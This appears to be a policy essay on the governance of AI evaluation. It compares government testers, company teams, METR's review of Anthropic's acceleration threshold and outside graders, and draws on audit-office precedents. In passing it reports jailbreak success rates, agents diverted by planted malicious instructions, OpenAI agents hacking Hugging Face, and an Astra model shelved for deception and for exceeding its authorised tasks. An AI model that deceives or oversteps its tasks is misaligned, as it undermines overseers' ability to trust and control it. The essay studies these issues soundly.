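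The centre compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model, and one American model cost 35% less on average for similar performance. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models. AI agents running on that DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as those running on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task.

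Besides these capability and safeguard findings, the centre counted how often models repeated misleading claims favoured by the Chinese Communist Party. Someone had to judge which claims were misleading and decide to make the party's claims a separate category. A tester in another country might also have looked for bias towards American positions.

In the same announcement Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that the results showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". This is an adequacy judgement that implies a recommendation, and it goes far beyond the tests. The centre had evaluated only one foreign company's models, all Chinese, so its results don't show whether a French or British model is dangerous. The tests also compared models with one another rather than with a limit, and the American models would have failed too if the limit were compliance with 1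 malicious request in 100.

AISI has studied the same company's models without such a message. It reports on its website that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, match the hacking skills of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. Anyone can download and run an open model, while a closed model's developer controls access to it.

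That finding is descriptive and highly relevant to policy. A safeguard that keeps hackers from using a closed model's abilities may delay them by only four to seven months, after which they can download a model with similar skills and run it without that safeguard. A minister could use this to argue for faster repairs to vulnerable computers, tighter chip controls, or giving up on chip controls because the gap has narrowed. AISI did not choose among these policies. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think AISI is well placed to act as an honest broker internationally, partly because it belongs to neither AI superpower.

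### When a minister draws the conclusion

A minister's comment doesn't change what kind of statement a finding is. DeepSeek's model complied with 94% of the requests, regardless of Lutnick's views on foreign AI. One way to check an announcement is to see whether the rest of it supports the minister's paragraph. AISI's letter supports Burnham's sense of urgency, but not his choice of a G20 compact as the remedy. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* does not support Narayan's claim about how seriously Britain takes the subject, and the DeepSeek evaluation supports only the part of Lutnick's message about DeepSeek.

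The minister's paragraph can still give a careful reader reason to believe the findings less. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that American models are safer than Chinese ones. She expects the testers to report "safer" 90% of the time if it is true and 10% of the time if it is false, so their report should raise her confidence to 90%. But if the minister's enthusiasm makes her suspect that they would report "safer" 60% of the time even when it was false, the same report should raise her confidence only to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.6), or 60%, even if the tests were flawless.

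Readers can recover some of that value when they can repeat the tests. DeepSeek's models are free to download, and the American centre used public benchmarks alongside private ones, so sceptics in other countries can rerun part of the comparison. AISI's letter is harder to check because its methods are mostly confidential and the companies supplied their own figures. Anyone outside government who wants to know whether GPT-6.2 Astra really misses half of the violations has to trust AISI or ask someone else with access to test it.

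## What company teams and outside evaluators say about safety policies

Apart from government testers, people who can test an unreleased model either work for the company that built it or have that company's permission. They can sometimes read its internal records and question its staff, which helps them see how the company's safety policy works in practice. But both groups depend on the company, its employees for wages and outside evaluators for access.

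### How a threshold turns a test result into a decision

Whoever sets the thresholds in a company's safety framework is judging whether its protections are adequate, because they decide how capable a model can become before those protections are no longer enough. Testers then report only whether a model has crossed a threshold, but that finding can still delay a release.

The effect of a safety threshold depends heavily on what the company does when tests are inconclusive. Suppose a framework requires extra protections for any model that can break into a well-protected network in at least 10% of its attempts. Testers run 20 attempts and every one fails. A model with a true success rate of 10% would still fail all 20 about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). A company that adds protections only when tests prove the need for them would release the model without them. Another company with the same threshold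 and results, which adds protections unless tests rule out the need and accepts a 5% risk of error, would want to see 29 failures in a row first.

The result also depends on how hard the testers try. A model given poor tools and too little time will fail 29 times no matter how dangerous it is. Kent worried about analysts who wondered which conclusion would please the boss. A company tester who wondered the same thing could steer the result through many small choices, such as which tools and how much time to give the model, without reporting anything false.

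### OpenAI's Astra models

In August 2026 OpenAI expanded its safety testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, although its testers had not proved that its forthcoming model, Astra, was dangerous. After internal evaluations, the company said it "cannot rule out" that the model had critical cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

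OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face the month before. OpenAI had already paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks after the hack, and it delayed certain larger training runs until 28 August, when new safety requirements were in place. Seetharaman of Reuters reported that Astra had no part in the hack, but the incident gave OpenAI's managers a strong reason to listen to their testers.

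In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had designated as reaching its "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) explains that threshold as the potential to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Reaching the threshold delayed the release and led OpenAI to limit the strongest cyber abilities to a small group of trusted testers, but it did not prevent the release.

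OpenAI also introduced an alignment evaluation that can block a model from internal use. Alignment tests examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend, rather than how much it can do. Weeks later, on 28 September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* that the company had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

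In this case OpenAI's testers supplied the measurements, and OpenAI set the standard and decided not to release the model. When it said the model "fell short of our standards", the company was judging whether its own product was adequate. From that statement alone, outsiders cannot tell how far the model fell short or whether the standard was demanding.

The shelving is some evidence that a company's testers can report bad results and have the company act on them. The evidence would be stronger if outsiders also knew when companies had released models despite their testers' doubts, but the public cannot tell those releases from any other launch.

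Companies also respond differently to similar worries. When OpenAI paused work in August, Anthropic had just insisted that its safety measures were strong enough that it did not need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The companies had different models and safeguards, so both could have been right. Checking Anthropic's claim required access to the company's internal information.

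### Anthropic's factor of two

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy includes a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Ajeya Cotra works at METR, a non-profit evaluator, but wrote about the threshold in a personal capacity. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that, under the version in force since July 2026, the threshold is met if Anthropic can "observe or expect" its overall capabilities to be advancing twice as fast as the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and if the increase is plausibly due to AI rather than to more computing power or other inputs.

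Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists a rewrite of this threshold among the changes to the company's policy since the previous report. A rewrite can make a threshold clearer or easier to stay under. Zhu found that companies often weaken commitments without clearly saying so, which is a good reason to compare the two versions.

In that August report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but "not yet by a factor of 2". METR read a private version that was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that exceeding 2 overall "seems plausible". METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

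If the best estimate is 1.97 and its error has a standard deviation of 0.3, the chance that the true figure exceeds 2 is about 46%. Anthropic suspected that its estimate ran high, which would lower that chance somewhat, but "not yet" is still a confident description of nearly even odds. If Anthropic had asked whether it could rule the threshold out, as OpenAI did for Astra that same month, it could not have done so with its own figures.

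Anthropic's public position changed in November, when it was about to sell shares to the public and had to describe its risks to investors. Cotra notes that early that month Anthropic wrote in its filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its findings on 5 November. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

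The order of events is consistent with METR's work having prompted the change but does not establish it, because Anthropic had signalled the change before METR published and had its own data throughout. The decision was Anthropic's alone, and METR could only say publicly what it thought the evidence showed.

The word "expect" lets a company act before a danger arrives, which matters if AISI's directors are right that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration may come late. But outsiders can hardly check what a company expects. In this case the word also let Anthropic declare the threshold met in November without conceding that the company had already crossed it in the summer.

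### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, held around 15 interviews, and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and use of AI. METR took no payment, but it had free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse the data. METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, Brinsa reports, so it relied on Anthropic's records of how they had performed.

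METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast, and not everyone on its team agreed with the main conclusion.

The public part of the argument uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR found that the score grew 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The interval covers uncertainty about each model's score but not about METR's choices in the analysis. Other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

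The estimate is sensitive to the pace assumed before October 2025. Suppose the index rose by 10 points a year before then and by 19 points a year afterwards. The ratio is 1.9. If the earlier period was unusually slow for Anthropic and its normal pace was 12 points a year, the ratio falls to about 1.6. METR's estimate similarly fell to 1.4 when it included models from every developer. Either Anthropic's earlier scores understated its progress, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

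METR is less certain about the cause. It confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but that other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. If the contributions simply add up, an 80% share of a doubling means that AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.8 times the old rate. Whether that meets the threshold depends on how strictly one reads "plausibly attributable".

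In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the best internal model sped them up about 12 times, which METR treated as very loose evidence. Cotra offers a way to reconcile this estimate with a doubling of the overall pace of progress. Researchers need computing power to test ideas as well as time to think of them, and if the two matter equally, progress in algorithms grows with the square root of the researchers' effective labour. Doubling the overall pace would require algorithms to progress 2 to 3 times as fast, because training compute also contributes and has not sped up. Researchers would therefore have to be 4 to 9 times as productive. In this simple model, a large effect on individuals produces a much smaller one on the company.

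### What METR could not show

In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR wrote that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR wrote that the company had redacted most of the evidence its evaluators found most informative. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that this evidence was redacted, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. It added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing everything might not have ended the argument.

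These redactions were heavier than in METR's earlier work. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and apart from exceptions it marked, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. In October 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the company's argument about models that might act against their developers' wishes. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. They called their work relatively lightweight because they had seen only the internal report.

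METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which accompanied the November assessment, went further into judgement. METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early warning threshold by then. It also suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

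METR had criticised Anthropic before, in a May 2026 review of the company's February risk report. METR (2026) agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but found the report's evidence inadequate to establish this. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that was too small, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion partly because of its own tests of the model, and would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It recommended a larger survey with more precise answers.

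The conclusions from these reviews are of several kinds.

| METR's conclusion | Kind of statement |
|---|---|
| Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before | A trend built from capability findings |
| AI probably accounts for most of the acceleration | A claim about cause, but about a technology and not a governance measure, so outside the six kinds |
| The mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe | Closest to an adequacy judgement, since most readers will take "low" to mean "low enough" |
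| Anthropic had plausibly crossed its own threshold by then | A step towards a compliance finding |
| The February report's evidence did not support its conclusion | A judgement of an argument, outside the six kinds |
| Anthropic should improve its staff survey | Recommendation |

None of these is a judgement about the effect of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, because none compares what the company did with what it would have done without the policy. METR can say whether the company's reasoning is sound and whether a threshold in the policy has been reached, but that doesn't show whether the policy makes anyone safer.

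### Anthropic's answer

Liam Byrne, who chairs the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November to ask about the redactions in METR's report. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) replied for the company on 4 December that it broadly agreed with METR's conclusions. White said the company would not give the committee the full report because the redacted information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that this made METR's work hard to verify, and called it a trade-off that Anthropic continued to assess.

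Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, had said much the same in November. According to an Associated Press report that Brinsa cites, many of METR's conclusions matched his own, though he thought it hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research.

Anthropic agreed with METR's estimate for well-specified tasks, but the threshold concerns overall capabilities and uses a different baseline. The company can therefore accept the estimate and still maintain that it had not observed the threshold being crossed. Cotra thinks the same evidence shows that Anthropic had already crossed it. The public cannot tell who is right, because most of the evidence that persuaded METR is redacted.

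The reason for the redactions is plausible, since details that would help rivals go faster could make AI development more dangerous, but it is also convenient, since any company would want to keep such details from its rivals. METR recorded Anthropic's reasoning without endorsing it, and observed that readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal". Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them as necessary to get the report at all. He suggests that Congress subpoena the full version, which would let some outsiders check it without giving it to rival developers.

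### Grading companies from outside

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, grades AI companies in its *AI Safety Index*. Its staff collect evidence from public documents and a questionnaire sent to the companies. A panel of outside experts then gives each company a letter grade in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks, governance and plans for controlling AI that is more capable than people. Each company's overall grade is the average of the experts' grades.

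The December 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index graded eight companies on 35 indicators. Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and the other five got grades in the D range. No company got more than a D for its plans to control AI that is more capable than people.

A C+ is a judgement of adequacy that any reader can understand, and readers won't mistake a D for approval. The objection is that the grades mix measurement with the graders' policy preferences. The Future of Life Institute, which chose the six graded areas, also organised the 2023 open letter asking developers to pause training their most powerful models. Someone who thinks fears about much more capable AI are exaggerated would not make preparing for it a sixth of the grade.

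A change of this kind can reverse a ranking. Suppose company A scores 3.0 out of 4 in five areas and 0 for its plans to control very capable AI, while company B scores 2.6 in all six. B has the higher average, 2.6 to 2.5. If the institute dropped the control area, A would lead 3.0 to 2.6, although neither company had changed its practices.

The grades still have some value, because the institute publishes one for each area and readers who disagree with its weighting can work out their own average. A bigger weakness is that the graders rely largely on what companies choose to reveal. As in the compliance study by Wang and colleagues, a company may get a low grade because its security is poor or only because it is secretive about it. Because the graders are independent of the companies, they lack the inside knowledge that METR had, but they are free to publish whatever evidence they have.

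### Whether outside evaluators should judge a company's policy

METR's experience is evidence against the argument that evaluators should show restraint because a company they criticise may not let them in again. Three months after METR publicly called Anthropic's February evidence inadequate, the company let METR's staff examine far more sensitive data. In October Anthropic went further, giving six METR evaluators workspace and company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

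Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, so it needs evaluators whom the public will believe. It had also promised stronger outside assessment in September. But a developer that had made no such promise could refuse the next visit with few consequences. Nobody can count the evaluators who softened a finding to avoid losing access, or the companies that never invited an evaluator. Anthropic can also limit criticism without ending METR's access, because it controls redactions.

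Limited information is a better reason for caution. An evaluator who has read only a company's own report can judge whether its argument is coherent, but not whether its facts are true. Jurkovic and colleagues handled this well by stating at the top of their review what they had and had not seen.

Yet in November the public had far less information than METR. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at released models could argue that, apart from one jump, the pace of progress had not changed. The acceleration was clear only in data that included models Anthropic had kept for internal use. METR was free to publish that trend, but Anthropic redacted its reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI. METR could either tell readers what it had concluded about AI's role or leave them to guess.

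Evaluators also worry that people will take their findings as an endorsement. A company could quote METR's agreement that the risk was low and leave out the doubt about the threshold. Disclaimers give limited protection. Cotra said at the start of her post that she had not worked on the assessment and that her opinions were not METR's, but Mowshowitz still labelled her "(METR)" when he quoted her conclusion that the threshold "has already been crossed". Readers may also take an evaluator's silence about a threshold as agreement that the company is still below it.

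The main argument for judging whether policies work is that raw scores mean little by themselves. Few people could interpret a finding that an index is growing 1.9 times as fast as before, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, without knowing that the company's own policy sets a threshold of 2. An evaluator can compare a result with that threshold without deciding how much risk is acceptable. METR could therefore say that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its threshold without claiming any authority over the company.

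An evaluator that said the line should be at 1.5, however, would be replacing the company's view of acceptable risk with its own, as the Future of Life Institute's graders do. It would need to be equally open with readers about its standards and explain why its view should count for more than the company's or the government's.

Judgements of either kind become less useful over time. Anthropic reported in August that it had "not yet" met the threshold. About 12 weeks later, METR said publicly that the company had plausibly crossed it by mid-July. Until early November, when Anthropic said in a filing that it might soon meet the threshold, the public had little information besides the August report.

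## Who should judge, and how to protect their independence

METR could dispute Anthropic's account of its own threshold only because Anthropic had let METR's staff in. The case for description rests partly on the premise that evaluators who judge policy will lose this kind of access. METR returned to Anthropic after criticising it, which is evidence against that premise, but METR is a single non-profit. The British and American government institutes both had trouble with access or independence in 2026, and neither institute's trouble visibly began with a verdict on policy.

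### Who lets the testers in

AISI has no legal power to obtain a model. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from it. According to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), American officials wanted to make sure US systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) noted that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. The administration reversed the request after 17 days, so American developers could again give AISI early access (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026).

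The stated reason had nothing to do with AISI's opinions. AISI lost access after publishing mostly capability and safeguard findings, much as supporters of description advise. The day after news of the reversal, it published its list of the practices developers most urgently needed, and in late November its directors sent the Prime Minister their letter. No developer has publicly withdrawn cooperation since. This is weak evidence that developers will tolerate such judgments, because by early December only days had passed since the letter, and a displeased developer could retaliate quietly by sending its next model late.

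A developer has reason to refuse testers access if the expected harm from public criticism exceeds the benefit of their visit. Suppose it values a visit at 10 units, because testers find flaws and their involvement reassures customers, and public criticism would do it 30 units of harm. If testers who only describe what models can do have a 20% chance of criticizing it publicly, the expected harm is 0.2 × 30, or 6 units, and the developer lets them in. If testers who also judge policies have a 50% chance, the expected harm is 15 units and it refuses.

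Parliament could reverse that refusal with a fine of more than 5. Large customers could do the same by buying only tested models, if that raised the value of a visit above 15. Restraint by AISI would not have helped in September. If the developer loses 20 by annoying the White House, it will turn away even testers who promise never to criticise anyone.

In *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists the lack of statutory powers over model access among ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. It also notes that most leading models come from companies in the United States and China, beyond British jurisdiction. Parliament could still make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain. Similarly, Article 92 of the European Union's AI Act allows the European Commission to request access to a general-purpose model to evaluate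 it, and the Commission can fine a developer that refuses.

A developer might respond to a British access law by launching late in Britain, or not at all. In September such a law would have forced OpenAI and Anthropic to choose between a British statute and an American request. The law would therefore help most against a company that is merely reluctant to give access. Narayan promised in October that the government "will legislate wherever necessary".

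### A testing centre without a director

The American centre, renamed CAISSI in 2026, has had a worse year. In April a new director lost the job within days. The next one resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute has been acting director since. By August the centre had stopped publishing its research, and members of Congress were asking why. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press investigation published by ABC News, reports these details. It also cites two anonymous former officials who said the White House had asked CAISSI officials to report to it informally.

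Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), published the previous month, makes that claim more credible. Citing The Information, it reports that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had invited both men to help manage the centre. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

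Critics told the Associated Press that officials might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that working close to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. This is Kent's dilemma about distance and closeness, except that Kent's analysts kept writing. Nobody has explained publicly why CAISI stopped publishing, so political pressure is only one possibility. Its best-known report had suited the administration by comparing Chinese models unfavourably with American ones, yet the centre still stopped. It could do so without breaking any rule, because none required it to publish.

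Britain has mixed testing and policy advice in a milder way. In September the Cabinet Office announced that Jade Leung would become both vice-chair of the AI Security Institute (AISI) and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce (*Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). She was giving up her full-time posts as AISI's chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's adviser on AI for personal reasons. She was also taking a part-time fellowship at the Hoover Institution, a policy research centre at Stanford University.

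Kent would have seen an advantage in this, because analysts cannot serve decision-makers whose thinking they do not know. The difficulty would come if AISI had to assess a measure that Leung, as vice-chair, had recommended to the taskforce. Davis's compromise let an analyst help make policy for a while and then return to analysis, whereas Leung holds both posts at once. Barring her from taking part in AISI's findings on any measure she had advised on would remove most of the problem, but the announcement contains no such rule. The risk comes from the arrangement, and nothing suggests that Leung has misused it.

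### How older institutions divided the work

Governments employed people to judge public programmes long before they tested AI, and gave them different permissions.

| Body | What it tells lawmakers or the public | What it leaves to others |
|---|---|---|
| National Audit Office, UK | Whether departments used their resources effectively | The merits of policy objectives |
| Congressional Budget Office, US | What a bill would cost and often what it would do | Recommendations |
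| Government Accountability Office, US | Whether programmes work, and what to change | Carrying out the changes |
| National Transportation Safety Board, US | Why an accident happened, and how to prevent another | Regulation |
| Office of Technology Assessment, US, 1972–1995 | The likely effects of a technology, with options for Congress | The choice of option |

The National Audit Office (NAO) works for Parliament. Under the National Audit Act 1983 its head, the Comptroller and Auditor General, may examine the "economy, efficiency and effectiveness" with which a department uses its resources, but may not question the merits of its policy objectives. If the law in the invented chemistry example existed in Britain, the NAO could report that officials had checked only half the developers' reports and could not tell whether filters had improved. It could not object that ministers gave dangerous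 chemistry too much priority. But when an objective is as vague as "make AI safe", the auditor has to decide what ministers meant before measuring their success, which gives her more influence over policy than the Act appears to allow.

The head of the UK's National Audit Office serves a single ten-year term and can be removed only by a vote of both Houses of Parliament, so no minister, including the Prime Minister, can dismiss an auditor whose findings are unwelcome.

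The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which Congress created in 1974, estimates the effects of proposed laws. Its first director, Alice Rivlin, decided that it would make no policy recommendations, and it has kept to that. Its estimates can still be politically damaging. In 2017 it projected that a Republican health bill would leave 23 million more people without insurance by 2026. That summer the House of Representatives voted down a proposal to abolish the CBO's budget analysis division.

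The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) was even more careful. Its governing board had six members from each party, and its reports set out options without choosing one. It produced about 750 studies, cost roughly $20 million a year, and closed in 1995 when a new Republican majority in Congress stopped funding it. Congress has never repealed the law that created it.

The CBO and the OTA both avoided recommendations, so that habit cannot explain why only the CBO survived. A better explanation is that Congress needs the CBO. Congressional budget procedures call for a CBO estimate before a committee's bill reaches the floor, but no bill had to wait for an OTA study. Critics also complained that OTA reports took too long, and the new majority wanted to show that it would cut Congress's own budget. Two cases cannot separate these causes, but they suggest that an office is safer when others cannot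 do their work without it.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes and recommends changes but cannot order them. Congress separated it from the Department of Transportation in 1974 because investigators sometimes have to find fault with the department's rules. Manufacturers help with the technical work, since they know their machines best, but the board writes the conclusions. Parties to a lawsuit for damages may not use its accident reports as evidence, which gives companies one less reason to withhold information. By law, the transportation secretary must reply in writing to the board's recommendations within 90 days and give reasons for any refusal.

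The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, has the widest remit. By law it evaluates the results of federal programmes, and agencies have 180 days to tell Congress what they have done about its recommendations. The president cannot dismiss its head, who serves a 15-year term.

That last protection has become more valuable. In May 2025 the White House removed Alvin Brown, the NTSB's vice-chair, before his term ended. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that recent Supreme Court decisions will significantly erode neutral technical oversight by independent agencies. One of them, *Slaughter*, concerned the president's power to dismiss a federal commissioner. Offices that belong to the legislature avoid this risk, but the legislature can still close them, as Congress did with the OTA.

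These precedents suggest four designs for AI: a single body that describes and judges in separate reports, a separate policy auditor, a body that offers options without choosing among them, and a body that recommends but cannot enforce.

### One body, two kinds of report

AISI already works roughly this way. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* described models, and its directors later gave their judgement in a letter. This design needs no new institution and leaves the judging to the people who know how the tests went.

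The main warning against having one institute both test models and judge policies is the CIA's experience in 1967, when its quarrel over the bombing of North Vietnam may have led it to give way on the count of enemy troops. If a minister resents an institute's verdict on a policy, the institute may likewise give way on its next set of test results, and publishing the two separately will not prevent that.

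A publication timetable would help more. The Bureau of Labor Statistics releases its job figures on dates it announces in advance, so when President Trump dismissed the commissioner in August 2025, the numbers were already public. An institute required to publish its capability and safeguard findings every quarter could argue with ministers about its judgements without putting publication of the findings at risk. It would still have to keep some results secret, such as a working method for getting past a filter, but it could say how many it had withheld and why.

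Congress is considering a version of this design. H.R. 9363 would write the American centre into law under another new name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The text that the House Science Committee took up in June, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), would not fix most of the centre's recent troubles.

| CAISSI's position in 2026 | What the bill would do |
|---|---|
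| No permanent director | Require an appointment within three months, with no fixed term |
| Research unpublished | Let the director publish evaluations, without requiring it |
| Officials reporting informally to the White House | Let the director send assessments and recommendations straight to two White House offices |
| Companies choose whether to take part | Keep testing agreements voluntary |
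| A budget of $10 million | Authorise $20 million a year, which Congress would still have to provide |
| No statute of its own | Create the centre in law, for five years |

The director would also assess whether developers were voluntarily adopting the centre's standards, and what stopped those that weren't. Those are judgements about how a policy is working. Under the bill, they could go to the president's staff without being made public, the reverse of the NAO's position.

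Another clause would bar federal, state and local governments from regulating a developer's activity using information the developer gave the centre about it. This would make it less risky for developers to let testers in, so more companies might agree to it. But if a tester learned from a developer's files that the developer had broken its safety framework, the tester could not use those files to help California enforce SB 53.

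The committee approved the bill unanimously, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called $20 million a year insufficient and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure. AISI, by comparison, has about $80 million. A centre that cannot afford its own experts and computers is less independent because it has to borrow them from the companies it tests.

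### A separate auditor

The National Audit Office (NAO) could already examine how well the British government's voluntary approach to AI is meeting the government's own aims. It could have given Chi Onwurah an answer about voluntary commitments from someone other than the minister responsible for them. This design would also keep testers out of arguments about whether the policy works, which is its main attraction for anyone worried about politicisation.

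Having a separate auditor judge policies may do less to protect AISI's access to developers than it seems. Developers care whether criticism is published, and hardly at all who publishes it. If the auditor relies on AISI's test results, a developer that expects a hostile audit has just as much reason to deny AISI access. The auditor would need its own right to evidence, and the NAO's statutory right covers government departments' papers, not OpenAI's. It would also need people who can tell a thorough test from a weak one, and most of those in government work at AISI.

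The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a separate system for auditing AI companies. It points out that safety claims about AI now rest on tests by the developers themselves or by outside firms they choose. It wants Congress to create a clearinghouse, under government oversight, that would accredit auditing firms, collect fees from companies that opt in, and assign each company an auditor. Caroline Siegel Singh, who co-wrote the proposal, also spoke to the Associated Press for its report on CAISSI.

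Some of the best evidence for assigning auditors, instead of letting companies choose them, comes from pollution control. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan describe a two-year experiment in Gujarat, India, where industrial plants chose and paid their own auditors. These auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For some randomly chosen plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had some readings repeated. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants cut their pollution.

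The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show that assignment alone was enough. Rechecking was probably important, and it is harder to do for AI models. An inspector can measure a chimney again next week, but someone retesting a model needs the same version, with the same tools and safeguards.

The voluntary fee is the weak part of the clearinghouse plan. A company that expects a bad audit can stay out. Few companies build the most advanced models, and if five of them paid equal shares, each could threaten to withdraw a fifth of the budget. A compulsory fee would solve that but would be harder to get through Congress.

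The White House has told leading developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *The strongest AI bills yet*. If the developers pick and pay the auditors themselves, the arrangement will resemble the one in Gujarat before the experiment. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that Britain's national accreditation service certify testing firms that meet requirements AISI helps to set. Certification would keep out incompetent auditors, but developers could still pick the most lenient certified one.

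### Options without a recommendation

An AI body modelled on the OTA would act as what Pielke calls an honest broker, setting out a minister's options and the likely effects of each. This design answers the democratic objection better than any other, because ministers still make the decision and Parliament can see which options they rejected.

It protects the analysts less well. In 1984 an OTA paper by the physicist Ashton Carter concluded that a near-perfect missile defence was too unlikely to guide policy. President Reagan had made missile defence a public ambition, and the Pentagon wanted the OTA to withdraw the paper. The OTA refused. Carter had made no recommendation, but his forecast that a policy would fail was enough to provoke political opposition, much as a CBO estimate did in 2017.

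Developers would not find the design easier on them either. The sentence "A limit of 5 dangerous answers in 100 would exclude two of the seven models now on sale" contains no recommendation, but the makers of those two models would still prefer that nobody published it.

The estimates would often be poor. The CBO has decades of data on taxes and health insurance, while nobody has yet measured whether an AI law reduces harm. Analysts writing an options paper on AI would have to give wide ranges and sometimes admit that no estimate was possible. Their choice of which options to include would also matter. If they left out a halt to training, for example, they would in effect rule it out without discussing it.

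The design would work better if select committees could commission options papers from AISI, as committees of Congress can ask the CBO for analysis. Questions would then not have to suit the government of the day, and Onwurah could have asked the experts directly. AISI would also need to work faster than the OTA, which drew complaints for its slowness. An options paper on frontier AI that took 18 months would describe models that developers had already replaced several times.

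### Recommendations that nobody has to obey

AISI's October list of urgently needed practices fits this design, except that nobody had to answer it. An NTSB-style duty to reply would be a modest remedy. Developers and ministers could still refuse, but they would have to give reasons in writing, by a deadline, that others could examine.

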